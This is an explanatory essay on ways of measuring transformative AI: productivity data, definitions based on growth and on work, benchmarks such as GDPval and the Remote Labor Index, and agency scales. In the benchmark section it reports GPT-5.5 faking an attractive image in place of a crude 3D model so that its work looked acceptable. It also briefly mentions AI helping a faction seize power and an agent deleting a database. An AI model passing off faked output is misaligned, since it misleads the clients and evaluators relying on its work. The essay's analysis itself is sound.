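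Workers also save some time that they don't use to produce more. ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank, cites a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis survey in which users of generative AI reported saving about 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week, or 5.5%. If all of the 40% of Americans who use AI at work saved that much, the total would be 2.2% of the country's working hours, several times the productivity gain of 0.3% calculated above. Some of the difference is probably exaggeration, as it was among METR's developers. But an employee who finishes early and reads the news still records 40 hours and produces no more than before, so the statistics correctly show no gain even though the employee has an easier week.

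Poor measurement can also make AI look better than it is. Arnon notes that his projections ignore changes in quality, which could be for the worse. If a company replaces helpful support staff with a bad chatbot, its costs fall and its measured productivity rises, even though its customers waste time. Mismeasurement also can't explain the software results, because Demirer and colleagues counted app use directly and found no increase either.

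### Agents newer than the data

Most of the evidence describes older AI. Yotzov and colleagues finished interviewing executives in January 2026. Chatterji and colleagues' records end in March 2026 and show people using ordinary chatbots, rather than agents, in nearly all cases. GPT-6 Astra came out in September, so a company that started using it right away would have had only a few weeks to change anything before the third quarter ended.

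Newer tools seem to have larger effects. In Demirer and colleagues' study, autocomplete raised the number of saved changes by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. Releases rose too, by 10% with autocomplete and 30% with all three tools. The gains also followed the dates of major model launches. If developers had only been getting better at using AI, the gains should have grown more smoothly.

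But people could have said in every year since ChatGPT appeared that the data were older than the latest model, and so far the measured effect has still been small once the data caught up. A newer model will change the result only if it removes an obstacle, for example by needing less checking. The timing explanation is therefore a more optimistic version of the one about missing abilities, in which newer models have something that the models in the data lacked.

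Economists disagree about whether the gains have begun. Imas, who keeps a running review called *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, changed his mind in March 2026, when he took a large upward revision to the national figures as a sign of AI's effect. Carollo and colleagues, writing later, still saw little effect.

### Wrong measure or late effect?

If the problem is slow reorganisation, generality may still be a good predictor of how much AI will eventually change the economy, but a poor one of when. Electricity had a large effect because it was useful almost everywhere, and the same could be true of AI. The timing explanation implies the same, but with a shorter wait. Mismeasurement doesn't count against generality either, since it means GDP is a poor measure of AI's effect.

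Bottlenecks are a problem for measuring generality by the number of tasks a system can do. A system that does 80% of the tasks in every job is very general, but the speed at which people do the rest still limits output. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) shows how long this could last. In the paper's model, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern of automation. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth becomes explosive, but not until around 2060, when machines take over the last bottleneck tasks. The results are preliminary and rely on ChatGPT's estimates of which tasks firms automated in the past. Still, the model supports both sides of the argument about generality, because breadth eventually matters enormously but most of its effect comes with the last few tasks.

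What the missing abilities imply depends on how we define a general system. Pennachin and Goertzel required one to learn new kinds of work, so by their standard the prediction that AGI would transform society is still untested. If a system is general because it can attempt nearly everything, then breadth was the wrong measure of how transformative AI is. Breadth was also the wrong measure if Acemoglu is right that AI will be worth using for only about 5% of tasks, however many it can attempt.

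Present data can't settle this. Korinek and colleagues describe three scenarios in which AI raises American GDP in 2030 by 1.6%, 8.3% or 32%. All three start from the same level of AI use in mid-2026, and almost all the difference between them appears after 2027. Several observations would help to tell the explanations apart sooner:

| Observation | Explanation it would support |
|---|---|
| Firms that redesign their work gain far more than firms that use the same model in their old routines | Slow reorganisation |
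| Output jumps soon after a new model appears, even at firms that have changed nothing else | Missing abilities, now arriving |
| Employers compete for reviewers and approvers while finished output grows slowly | Bottlenecks |
| AI gets cheaper and better, but people stop finding new work for it | Small scope |
| People would demand a lot of money to give up AI, yet output barely rises | Mismeasurement |

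New companies offer a particularly good test because they have no old routines to replace. Chatterji and colleagues cite research by Kim and Koning showing that start-ups built around AI are smaller and have fewer layers of management than comparable firms. If these start-ups also produce much more per worker with the same models as older firms, the older firms' routines are probably the main obstacle. If they don't, reorganisation won't be enough, and the models or the remaining human work must be limiting output.

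## Can AI be rated by the size of the change it causes?

Rating AI by its effects is the most direct way to measure how transformative it is, but nobody can do it reliably until many of the effects have happened. Such a rating ignores generality, so an AI that could only design cheap fusion power stations might score far higher than a chatbot that attempted everything and changed little.

### Karnofsky's definition

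AI with a very large effect is usually called *transformative AI*. Holden Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) defined it as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. At the time, Karnofsky led Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and was deciding which causes to fund. He therefore cared about how many people AI would affect and how deeply, and set aside questions such as whether a machine would be conscious.

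Because this definition leaves a lot to judgement, he added a more detailed one. AI is transformative if it meets at least one of three conditions:

- It can do everything that human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that people later credit as the main cause of such a transition.
- It can do the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs, or over half of its wages, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people.
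- It is itself the main cause of such a transition, as surveillance systems or autonomous weapons might be.

Only the third condition is purely about effects. The second is about what AI can do and what it costs, and the first combines capability and effects. Karnofsky thought that AI meeting the detailed definition would probably meet the short one too, but he noted that neither strictly implies the other. For example, AI might be able to do half the world's work but not be allowed to do it.

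He didn't require generality because AI could have this much impact by outperforming people in only a few areas. For example, it might read the scientific literature, propose hypotheses and design experiments so well that technology advanced as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, while lacking many ordinary human abilities. The benefits and risks of such a system could be very different from those of a machine that outperforms people at everything, and he didn't want to overlook them. He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, partly because many routes to it did not require copying most of what a human brain does.

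### Levels of transformation

In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Luke Muehlhauser complained that most readers took the term too weakly. They had heard a lot about a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually means something much smaller. To show what he meant, he charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history. They changed far more after the first industrial revolution than around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, the two world wars, or what people call the second and third industrial revolutions. An AI that changed these measures only as much as a world war did would fall well short of transformative in his sense.

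Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, dealt with the confusion by splitting the term in two:

- **Transformative AI** brings practically irreversible change to most important parts of life, as electricity did.
- **Radically transformative AI** changes civilisation as fundamentally as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

AI that Karnofsky and Muehlhauser call transformative is therefore "radically transformative" on this scale. A later version of the paper adds a lower level for lasting change in a single area.

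A change is practically irreversible if no group, however motivated, knowledgeable and rich, could undo it. Electricity qualifies because shutting it off would stop hospitals and trade and kill a great many people. Irreversibility isn't enough, since the QWERTY keyboard has survived for well over a century without transforming society. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone therefore also consider how fundamental, extreme and general the change is. "General" here describes how much of society changes, so a system that does only one thing could still cause a very general change.

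Their paper ranks the two revolutions above electricity and treats nuclear weapons as transformative in a narrower sense. It lists the internet, with the computer, among the technologies comparable to electricity. It leaves open where current AI belongs, so the last row below is a judgement based on AI's measured effects:

| Technology | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Farming; steam power and the growth that followed | Radically transformative | Hunter-gatherers settled down; later, self-sustaining economic growth began |
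| Electricity | Transformative | It changed most of daily life for good, but did not by itself change the nature of civilisation |
| The internet | Transformative | It affects most of life and would be extremely hard to give up |
| Nuclear weapons | Transformative in one area | They permanently changed war and diplomacy, but few other parts of life |
| AI in late 2026 | At most transformative in one area | Many people use it, but most firms could probably return to their 2022 methods at modest cost |

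Programming is the area most likely to show a large change from AI. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes AI's economic impact as disappointing except in coding and telemarketing.

Steam power rates higher than electricity partly because of how Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone attribute growth. They count the long period of growth that followed steam power as part of the industrial revolution, though electricity and the internal combustion engine produced much of it, and they judge electricity only by its own effects. They acknowledge that there is no clear evidence that any single technology has caused radical change by itself, and that clusters of technologies seem to have done so. They suggest that AI might count as a cluster, because the same methods produce language software, computer vision and robots that learn.

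### Thresholds of economic growth

Other definitions replace the historical comparison with a number. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times faster if people used it wherever it was profitable. Daniel Kokotajlo quotes this definition in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) puts her threshold at roughly 20% to 30% growth a year and calls anything above 30% "explosive growth".

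The time an economy takes to double at a constant growth rate *g* is:

doubling time = ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g)

An economy growing at 3% a year doubles in about 23 years (0.693 ÷ 0.0296), while one growing at 30% doubles in about 2.6 years (0.693 ÷ 0.262). Over 25 years, the first roughly doubles and the second becomes about 700 times larger.

A growth rate of 30% would be unprecedented, but Davidson points out that growth has increased tenfold before:

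| Annual growth of world output | First exceeded | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 5000 BCE | About 2,300 years |
| 0.3% | 1400 | About 230 years |
| 3% | Shortly after 1900 | About 23 years |
| 30% | Not yet | 2.6 years |

The early figures in the table are rough estimates, and nothing in economics requires growth to rise in multiples of ten, so the table doesn't establish that 30% comes next.

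A simple growth rate can also mislead after a disaster. If world output fell from 100 to 70 and recovered to 95 the next year, it would have grown 36% in that year, but the world would still be poorer than before the disaster. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, avoids this by counting growth as explosive only if output exceeds 130% of its highest level in any earlier year.

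Numerical thresholds make forecasts easier to compare if they set the same conditions. Cotra put the chance of transformative AI by 2100 at about 80%, whereas the 2023 review put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by then at about 50%. Some of that gap may come from Cotra's assumption about use, since AI that could speed up growth tenfold might exist in 2100 without people having used it widely enough to do so.

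Economists have also proposed a much lower threshold. In *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal call AI transformative if total factor productivity, which is output per unit of all inputs, grows at least three to five times as fast as its historical average (reported in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). If that average were 1% a year, 3% to 5% would be enough. Productivity growth at that pace would by itself double output in 14 to 23 years, compared with less than three years at Davidson's threshold. In a 2024 draft of the paper, titled *The Economics of Transformative AI*, they had expected no single indicator to have a sharp boundary and recommended watching many, from wages to energy use.

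An economy can meet the threshold for output growth without meeting the one for productivity. Binder's fully automated economy doubles its output about every year just by building more robots and computers. This would be the fastest growth in history, but inputs grow as fast as output, so total factor productivity doesn't grow.

In *Comments on GWP Growth*, a review of Davidson's report, Korinek asks a more basic question, "growth in what?" GDP was designed around human beings, and it values goods at the prices people pay. In an economy where machines mostly made things for other machines, a thousandfold rise in output might be a poor guide to how people lived.

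### Size without direction

All these definitions measure how much AI changes the world, not whether the change is good. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies risks from AI, gives examples of transformative AI that wouldn't need to be highly general. In one, narrow AI makes energy so plentiful that poverty ends. In another, a totalitarian state uses AI to defeat its rivals and stay in power indefinitely. Both would score very high under these definitions. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* focuses mainly on the risk that even fast growth could leave most people worse off relative to the owners of AI.

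The measure also works better for AI as a whole than for any one system. Suppose that 40 specialised programs, each useful in one industry, together doubled the growth rate. The combined effect would be clear, but no one could say how much each program contributed, since each might be worth little without the others. So a government could use the measure to recognise a transformation by narrow systems, but not to identify which system to regulate.

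### Effects that arrive too late

Kokotajlo objects that growth would speed up too late to serve as a warning. He is most concerned about a *point of no return*, after which people could do little to reduce the risks from AI, and he thinks it could come years before any change in growth. An AI that cost a million dollars a day to run would be far too expensive to replace office workers, but a single copy might be enough to guide a political faction to power. Seizing power can also take less time than building factories and displacing established firms; Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. Rival governments might keep their best AI off the market, in which case it would add little to economic output.

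His main precedent is European conquest. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, but world output was still on the path it had followed since antiquity. Growth picked up strongly only around 1850, so people in Mexico who relied on it to detect the change would have noticed more than three centuries late.

The example shows that power can change hands before growth accelerates, but it doesn't show that this will happen with AI, and Kokotajlo warns against relying on the analogy. In *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor defend growth as a good proxy for whatever fundamental economic change we care about. Both views can be right, because growth may measure a change well in hindsight but give no useful warning of it. Growth can also miss changes outside the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the internet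 barely affected GDP, although it counts as transformative on Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's scale.

Smaller effects might give early warning of larger ones. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think it very unlikely that radically transformative AI would arrive without merely transformative AI before it. But a lower level doesn't always lead to a higher one. Nuclear weapons, for example, changed war without causing a broader transformation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest watching share prices and interest rates, which can move as soon as investors expect faster growth, though those expectations may be wrong.

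### Who decides what counts

The effects of a system also depend on the society that uses it, so the same model could look transformative in one country and unimportant in another. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that steam engines, for example, also needed coal, capital, skilled workers and buyers. They remark that if steam power had been enough, the Roman Empire would have had the industrial revolution. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the ancient steam device was a spinning toy that could not have drained a mine.

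People also disagree about what "transformative" means. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone quote a 2018 definition by Horowitz that would include ChatGPT, since it covers AI that can "go beyond a narrow task" but falls short of superintelligence. At the other extreme, *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* requires machines to do every economically valuable task better than people. At a 2025 conference on transformative AI, Agrawal and colleagues asked economists to assume something like a "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning millions of systems as capable as the brightest people and 10 to 100 times faster.

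The last two definitions return to abilities, and for good reason, because we can't predict AI's effects from a definition based purely on them. If transformative AI is defined as whatever transforms society, saying that it will transform society is true but uninformative. An economist who wants to work out how AI would affect wages has to start from what the AI can do.

### "If widely deployed"

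A common fix is to rate AI by the change it would cause if people used it widely. Epoch AI, as quoted by Convergence Analysis, defines transformative AI as AI that "if deployed widely, would precipitate a change comparable to the industrial ...". Cotra's assumption that people use AI wherever it is profitable has the same effect. A system can then count as transformative as soon as its developers finish it, even if the law keeps it out of hospitals for another 20 years.

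But this rating depends on what a model would do if enough people used it properly and firms reorganised around it, which nobody can observe. When a model has little effect, its admirers can say that too few people used it properly, while its critics can say that it wasn't good enough, and national statistics fit both explanations. Waiting for firms to reorganise won't settle the question, because the model's developers will have replaced it several times by then.

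"Widely" is also vague about time. Suppose developers stopped improving AI today, and 30 years of reorganisation around existing models would change society as much as the industrial revolution did. Next year's models might have done so in ten years, and the following year's in three. All of them would be transformative if widely deployed, so the definition would no longer identify a particular advance to watch for. Adding a deadline would help, but applying the definition would again require predicting how quickly laws and firms change.

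The closest available evidence comes from a firm that already uses AI wherever it can. But some of that firm's gain may come from taking customers from rivals, and that part would disappear if every firm did the same. Studying one firm also can't show the new industries that appear once a technology is widespread. For example, someone who studied one electrified factory in 1900 would not have learned about television.

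Narayanan and Kapoor argue that laboratory tests can't supply the missing evidence either, because none reproduces the complexity of real workplaces. Their argument is persuasive for the economy as a whole but too strong for individual jobs. An employer can give an AI system a bookkeeper's work for six months, count the errors and the hours of supervision, and compare the cost with a bookkeeper's salary. Karnofsky's second condition needs this kind of evidence and doesn't require anyone to guess how society would respond.

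## Can AI be rated by the paid work it can do?

The share of paid work that AI can do is a more practical measure than its eventual effect on society, because researchers can test a system on real work before employers adopt it. But the result depends heavily on which work they choose. In 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals on 85% of the tasks in one test of paid work and on 6% of the projects in another.

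### From jobs to "economically valuable work"

Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, suggested in 2005 that the field replace Turing's imitation game with an "employment test". To pass it, AI programs "must be able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans" (quoted in Foresight Institute's *Robo habilis*). Researchers could measure progress by the fraction of jobs that machines could do acceptably. The sample jobs in Nilsson's lecture slides include financial examiner, receptionist, housekeeper and roofer's helper, so a system without a body would fail many of them however well it wrote. *What is AGI?* (2013), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, ranks the test as harder than having a robot earn a university degree.

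Nilsson wanted engineers to pass his test by building general-purpose systems that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs, rather than a separate machine for each job. But a thousand narrow programs that each did one job would get the same score as one system that had learned all thousand.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is stricter than Nilsson's test because machines must outperform people, not just do the job acceptably, but looser because they must do so for only most of the work. The company has since put less emphasis on the term. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the principles published in April 2026 by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, focus more on the present.

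Defining AGI by the work it can do avoids having to decide what intelligence is. The philosopher Shannon Vallor compares "general intelligence" to phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off, because researchers now explain intelligence as a set of separate capabilities. 4 gravitons' *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* replies that "word processor" isn't a scientific category either, yet everyone knows which tasks it covers. AGI could likewise mean a machine that can do enough intellectual tasks for employers to use it instead of hiring people. As the post points out, word processors changed offices without doing everything a secretary did, but they didn't transform the economy.

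### Every task or every occupation

Katja Grace and her colleagues, who survey AI researchers about the future of the field, use two stricter concepts:

- **High-level machine intelligence** exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
- **Full automation of labour** exists when unaided machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

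Both concern what machines could do, whether or not anyone uses them. Survey respondents must also ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

The only difference between the two definitions is that one counts tasks and the other counts occupations. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should be able to do every occupation too. Yet the researchers' median dates for the two, which Aguilera Briones cites, are almost 70 years apart. Perhaps they thought a job involves more than its separate tasks, such as noticing what needs doing next, though if machines must do that well, it is also a task and the first definition already includes it. The wording may also have mattered. The survey asked about particular occupations, such as surgeon and lorry driver, before asking about all of them, and it is easier to think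 of obstacles to replacing a surgeon than to automating "every task". Whatever the reason for the gap, a forecast about tasks can't be used as a forecast about jobs.

### What "most" work could mean

The charter avoids "every", but it doesn't specify what "most" refers to. Imagine an economy of 100 people who all work the same hours. Twenty have office jobs they could do from home and earn $100,000 each, and the other 80 earn $50,000 each, so the office workers earn a third of all wages. An AI system can do 80% of the work in every office job and none of the work elsewhere. It covers about 27% of the wage bill (0.8 × ⅓), but other ways of counting give very different answers:

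| What counts | Share the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Whole jobs | 0% |
| Hours of work | 16% |
| Jobs in which it can do most of the work | 20% |
| Wages | 27% |
| Remote work only | 80% |

The system can do "most economically valuable work" only if physical work doesn't count. Even the 27% assumes that every hour of an office job is worth the same to the employer. But a law firm may pay a partner mostly for one hour of judgement a day. An AI that did the other seven hours would then do much less than seven-eighths of what the firm pays for.

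The rating also depends on which year's jobs are used. In 1800 about three-quarters of American workers farmed, and machines have since taken over most of that work. An autonomous tractor and a few other farm machines would come close to meeting OpenAI's definition if it were applied to the jobs of 1800.

Updating the list causes the opposite problem. Suppose the employers in the example automate the 80%, and their office staff spend all their time on work the AI can't do. The AI's share of the new wage bill is zero, although it can do everything it could before. Karnofsky avoided this by tying his definition to the jobs of 2016. But a fixed list goes out of date, and the market for freelance work is already changing. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that clients were combining tasks in new ways and setting larger budgets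 for projects that involved AI.

### GDPval

OpenAI released a test called GDPval in 2025 to measure what models can do at work before the effects reach economic statistics. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes how the company built it. OpenAI started with the nine industries that contribute most to American GDP and chose 44 occupations in which people do much of the work on a computer. Experts then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all, of which 220 are public. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a quote for a customer, using a price list and international standards found on the web.

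Professionals also did the tasks, taking about seven hours per task on average. Expert judges compare the model's work with the professional's and pick the better one or call it a tie. The main score is the share of tasks on which the model wins or ties.

The gap between two models can depend on whether ties are counted. GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of its comparisons and tied 14%, while another version of GPT-5.2 won 50% and tied 21%. Pro leads by ten percentage points if only wins count, but by three if ties count too. Brand and Burnham prefer to include ties because on some tasks the professional's work leaves little room for improvement.

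By April 2026 the best models matched or beat the professionals in most comparisons. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* reports that GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of the time, Claude Opus 4.7 80.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 67.3%.

OpenAI then stopped reporting this comparison when it released new models. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) instead gives results from GDPval-AA, a version run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. OpenAI's September tables for GPT-6 Astra leave out both versions but include Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional workflows in 55 fields, on which Astra scored 59.3%.

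GDPval-AA compares models with one another on the 220 public tasks and gives them Elo ratings, as in chess. The expected result depends on the difference between two ratings:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−difference ÷ 400))

An expected score of 0.75 means a model should win three comparisons in four if there are no ties. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* listed Claude Opus 5.5 first at 1,866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full at 1,857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1,856. Each rating has a margin of about 26 points, so the three are effectively tied. Under the formula, Opus 5.5 should win about 82% of its comparisons with the DeepSeek model whose rating is fixed at 1,600. Its rating doesn't measure how it would do against a person.

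An earlier version did include people. systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2* puts the professionals' work at about 1,000 points on that scale, where GPT-5.5 scored 1,494. Taken literally, this gap means GPT-5.5 should beat professionals about 94% of the time. OpenAI reported a lower figure, 84.9%, even though it counted ties as wins. The setups differed, and extrapolating across such a large gap is unreliable, so the ratings are better for comparing models with each other than with people.

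### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI instead built the Remote Labor Index from projects that clients had already paid for. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* explains that 358 freelancers on Upwork supplied the projects, and that the researchers kept 240 out of 550. The projects include product design, architecture, animation, music and data analysis, and originally cost about $144,000 in total. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few large ones raise the averages to 29 hours and $633.

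The AI agent gets the client's brief and files and has to deliver finished work. Three evaluators compare this work with the freelancer's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent managed 2.5%. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, published in July 2026, gives newer results:

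| Model | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |

Chinese coverage from that month gives Fable 5 a score of 16.1%, because US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 projects. The results predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

Part of the improvement came from a better setup. Agents now had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs, a powerful graphics processor when they needed one, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5. Half the projects had cost their clients $200 or less, so an agent that spent its full $150 would sometimes have cost at least as much as the freelancer.

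The automation rate counts every project equally, whatever its price. An agent that completed only the cheaper half of the projects would have an automation rate of 50%. But those 120 projects, at no more than $200 each, would be worth at most $24,000, or about a sixth of the total, so Scale Labs also measures the dollars an agent would have earned.

The researchers tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge that opened the files and inspected them as a client would. They adjusted it to match human verdicts on older AI models and then applied it to newer ones. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times as many as the human evaluators did. In one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture, while the actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D file in design software, which AI agents are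 still bad at. But the AI judge ranked the AI models in nearly the right order. AI judging may therefore be good enough to show which AI model is better, but not how much of the work a model can do.

### Why the two tests disagree

GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on GDPval and 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index mainly because the two contain different kinds of work. GDPval consists largely of research and writing, which language models do best. The Remote Labor Index's freelance projects mostly produce visual or audio work, because evaluators had to be able to judge the results by looking or listening. Brand and Burnham point out that models are generally weaker at such work. Until recently, models also lacked suitable tools. For example, the test computers ran Linux, which Photoshop doesn't support.

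Within the Remote Labor Index, agents did no worse on longer projects, so length probably doesn't explain why they did worse there than on GDPval, even though the freelance projects took people about four times as long as GDPval's tasks. Agents could finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly.

Neither score estimates how much of the economy AI could automate. GDPval has 30 tasks for each occupation, regardless of how many people work in it or how much they earn. The Remote Labor Index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and leaves out physical work, projects that involve talking to clients, and those whose results take months to judge. Freelance projects may also be unusually easy to hand over, because the client has already written down what is needed.

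Both tests give the model one set of instructions and all the necessary files. An employee often has to find out which files matter and what the boss wants. A third test, APEX-Agents, recreates some of this difficulty by giving agents many irrelevant files along with tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law. Experts need about two hours for each task, and the best model in February 2026 scored only 30%. The irrelevant files may not be the only reason for the low score, because the designers also revised the tasks to make them harder for models.

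The test closest to an actual job may be one at a single employer. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models regular work from their own research group, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and scored the results against the group's usual standards. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, averaging 65%. That doesn't mean they could do 65% of the jobs there, since an employer can't publish a chart that only partly meets its standards. Consistent with this, none of the six models in the group's later test met the standard for an employee.

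Brand and Burnham expect higher scores on such tests to mean that AI is more useful, but mainly as an assistant. Even if a model scored perfectly on GDPval, people would still have to decide what needs doing, give instructions and check the results. So far, GDPval scores have been poor predictors of economic change. Models reached 85% while AI's estimated effect on American productivity was still about 0.3%. The Remote Labor Index looks more realistic, but partly because its creators chose work that models happen to be bad at. If image and video tools improved quickly, its score could rise sharply while most office jobs hardly changed.

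### Profit as a test

Another option is to count what customers pay for AI, as a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest early backer, once did. The news site The Information reported in December 2024 that the companies had agreed in 2023 to treat AGI as achieved when OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profit due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's new technology once AGI arrived, so a high threshold protected it from OpenAI suddenly announcing that its latest chatbot was AGI.

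OpenAI and Microsoft dropped the profit test in October 2025. Under their new agreement, an independent panel of experts had to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would last until 2032, even for models developed after AGI. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI.

A revision in April 2026 removed that condition too. OpenAI's payments now continue until 2030, up to a cap, regardless of its technical progress. Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI sells GPT-6 Astra through Amazon's cloud as well as Microsoft's. The two companies with the most money at stake have therefore stopped using profit to define AGI, and then made AGI matter much less to their deal.

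Profit is useful as a measure because accountants can check it and customers don't usually keep paying for work that doesn't help them, but it depends as much on competition as on ability. Suppose AI could do work that now costs employers $1 trillion a year in wages. A single company that controlled the technology might charge $500 billion for it and keep most of that as profit. If ten companies had equally good models, competition might push the price down to the cost of computing, say $20 billion, and leave almost no profit. The AI would do the same work in both cases, and society would gain at least as much in the second.

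A company can also make a large profit without automating any jobs. Google's parent company, Alphabet, made about $100 billion in 2024 alone, mostly from advertising. A test based on actual profit would also give its result as late as a test based on economic growth. The 2023 contract avoided this delay by using the profit OpenAI's systems *could* earn, but someone then had to forecast that profit.

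### Ability, price and demand

Any measure of paid work depends on several things unrelated to AI's ability, including price. High-level machine intelligence has to be cheaper than people, so a model that costs $200 an hour to run fails the test for a $50-an-hour job. If chips become five times cheaper, the same model passes at $40 an hour, even though its abilities haven't changed. Including the price makes sense when predicting whether employers will use AI, but it can hide a dangerous ability that someone is willing to pay a lot for.

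Laws also affect the result. If a hospital must have a doctor sign every diagnosis, an AI that diagnoses perfectly still can't do the doctor's whole job there. The surveys avoid this problem by asking what machines could do, but a measure based on sales or profit can't avoid it. Demand can change too. When AI makes translation nearly free, people may translate far more but spend less on it, so the market value of the AI's work falls even though it does more.

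These are reasons to report ability, price and adoption separately. For example, testers could report that an agent completes 16% of a fixed set of projects at a cost of no more than $150 each. Anyone could then see whether a later improvement came from better work or cheaper chips.

Other effects never appear in wages. A robot that cooked, cleaned and looked after elderly relatives would change life in millions of homes, but most of that work is unpaid. A measure based on paid work would count the robot's work only if it replaced someone hired, such as a housekeeper. The measure would also leave out harm. A system that could only break into banks would do no economically valuable work, but a government would have good reason to worry about it.

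Scientific discovery is the most important omission for predicting a transformation. About 10 million of the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers are researchers, so an AI that could do all research and nothing else would cover about 0.3% of jobs. Its share of wages would be somewhat higher, because researchers earn more than most people, but still tiny. It would fall far short of the charter's definition of AGI. Yet Trammell and Korinek found that automating research alone might make growth explosive.

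## Can AI be rated by its agency?

Agency is the degree to which a system pursues goals through its own actions with little supervision. It is a good guide to how closely people need to watch an AI system and how directly the system can cause harm, but not to how much it will change the world, because people can supply the agency it lacks.

The argument for rating AI by agency is that AI changes more by carrying out work than by answering questions. A chatbot can list cheaper electricity suppliers for a company and draft a letter to the current one, but someone still has to send the letter, compare the offers and sign a contract. An agent with the same knowledge and access to the company's email and accounts could do all of that. On this view, broad models have had little economic effect because most people use them only for answers, and a person has to spend time acting on each one. The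 view fits Chatterji and colleagues' finding that large organisations still used chatbots far more than agents.

### Four dimensions

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, divide agency into four dimensions and rate each from 0 to 5. *Autonomy* is the ability to act without outside direction, *efficacy* is the power to affect the surroundings, *goal complexity* is how complicated a goal the system can pursue, and *generality* is the range of tasks it can handle. Three of the scales are simple lists:

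| Level | Autonomy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the user dictates | No goal | No task |
| 1 | Does one task alone | One goal, pursued directly | One task |
| 2 | Does several tasks alone, with a person ready to take over | One goal that needs a complex series of actions | A group of closely related tasks |
| 3 | Does most tasks alone, but needs a person for critical decisions | Several subgoals, pursued fairly directly | Several different fields |
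| 4 | Does everything alone in certain circumstances | Many subgoals to balance and put in order | Most human cognitive fields |
| 5 | Does everything without oversight | Sets its own goals and interprets vague ones | All human cognitive tasks |

Efficacy depends on how much a system can change and where it acts. A system that can only observe rates 0. One with a minor impact inside a simulation rates 1, and the rating rises by one if the impact is intermediate and by two if it is comprehensive. It also rises by one if the system affects the real world through people, and by two if it acts on physical objects itself. An agent that deletes a company's database has no obvious place on this scale, because the database is neither a simulation nor a physical object and the agent can reach it without going through people.

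### Three systems compared

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rated ChatGPT-3.5 themselves. The other two rows use their scales to rate AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and a coding agent that works on live software and asks a person about important decisions. Another rater might reasonably move some of these ratings by a level.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
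| AlphaFold | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Coding agent | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

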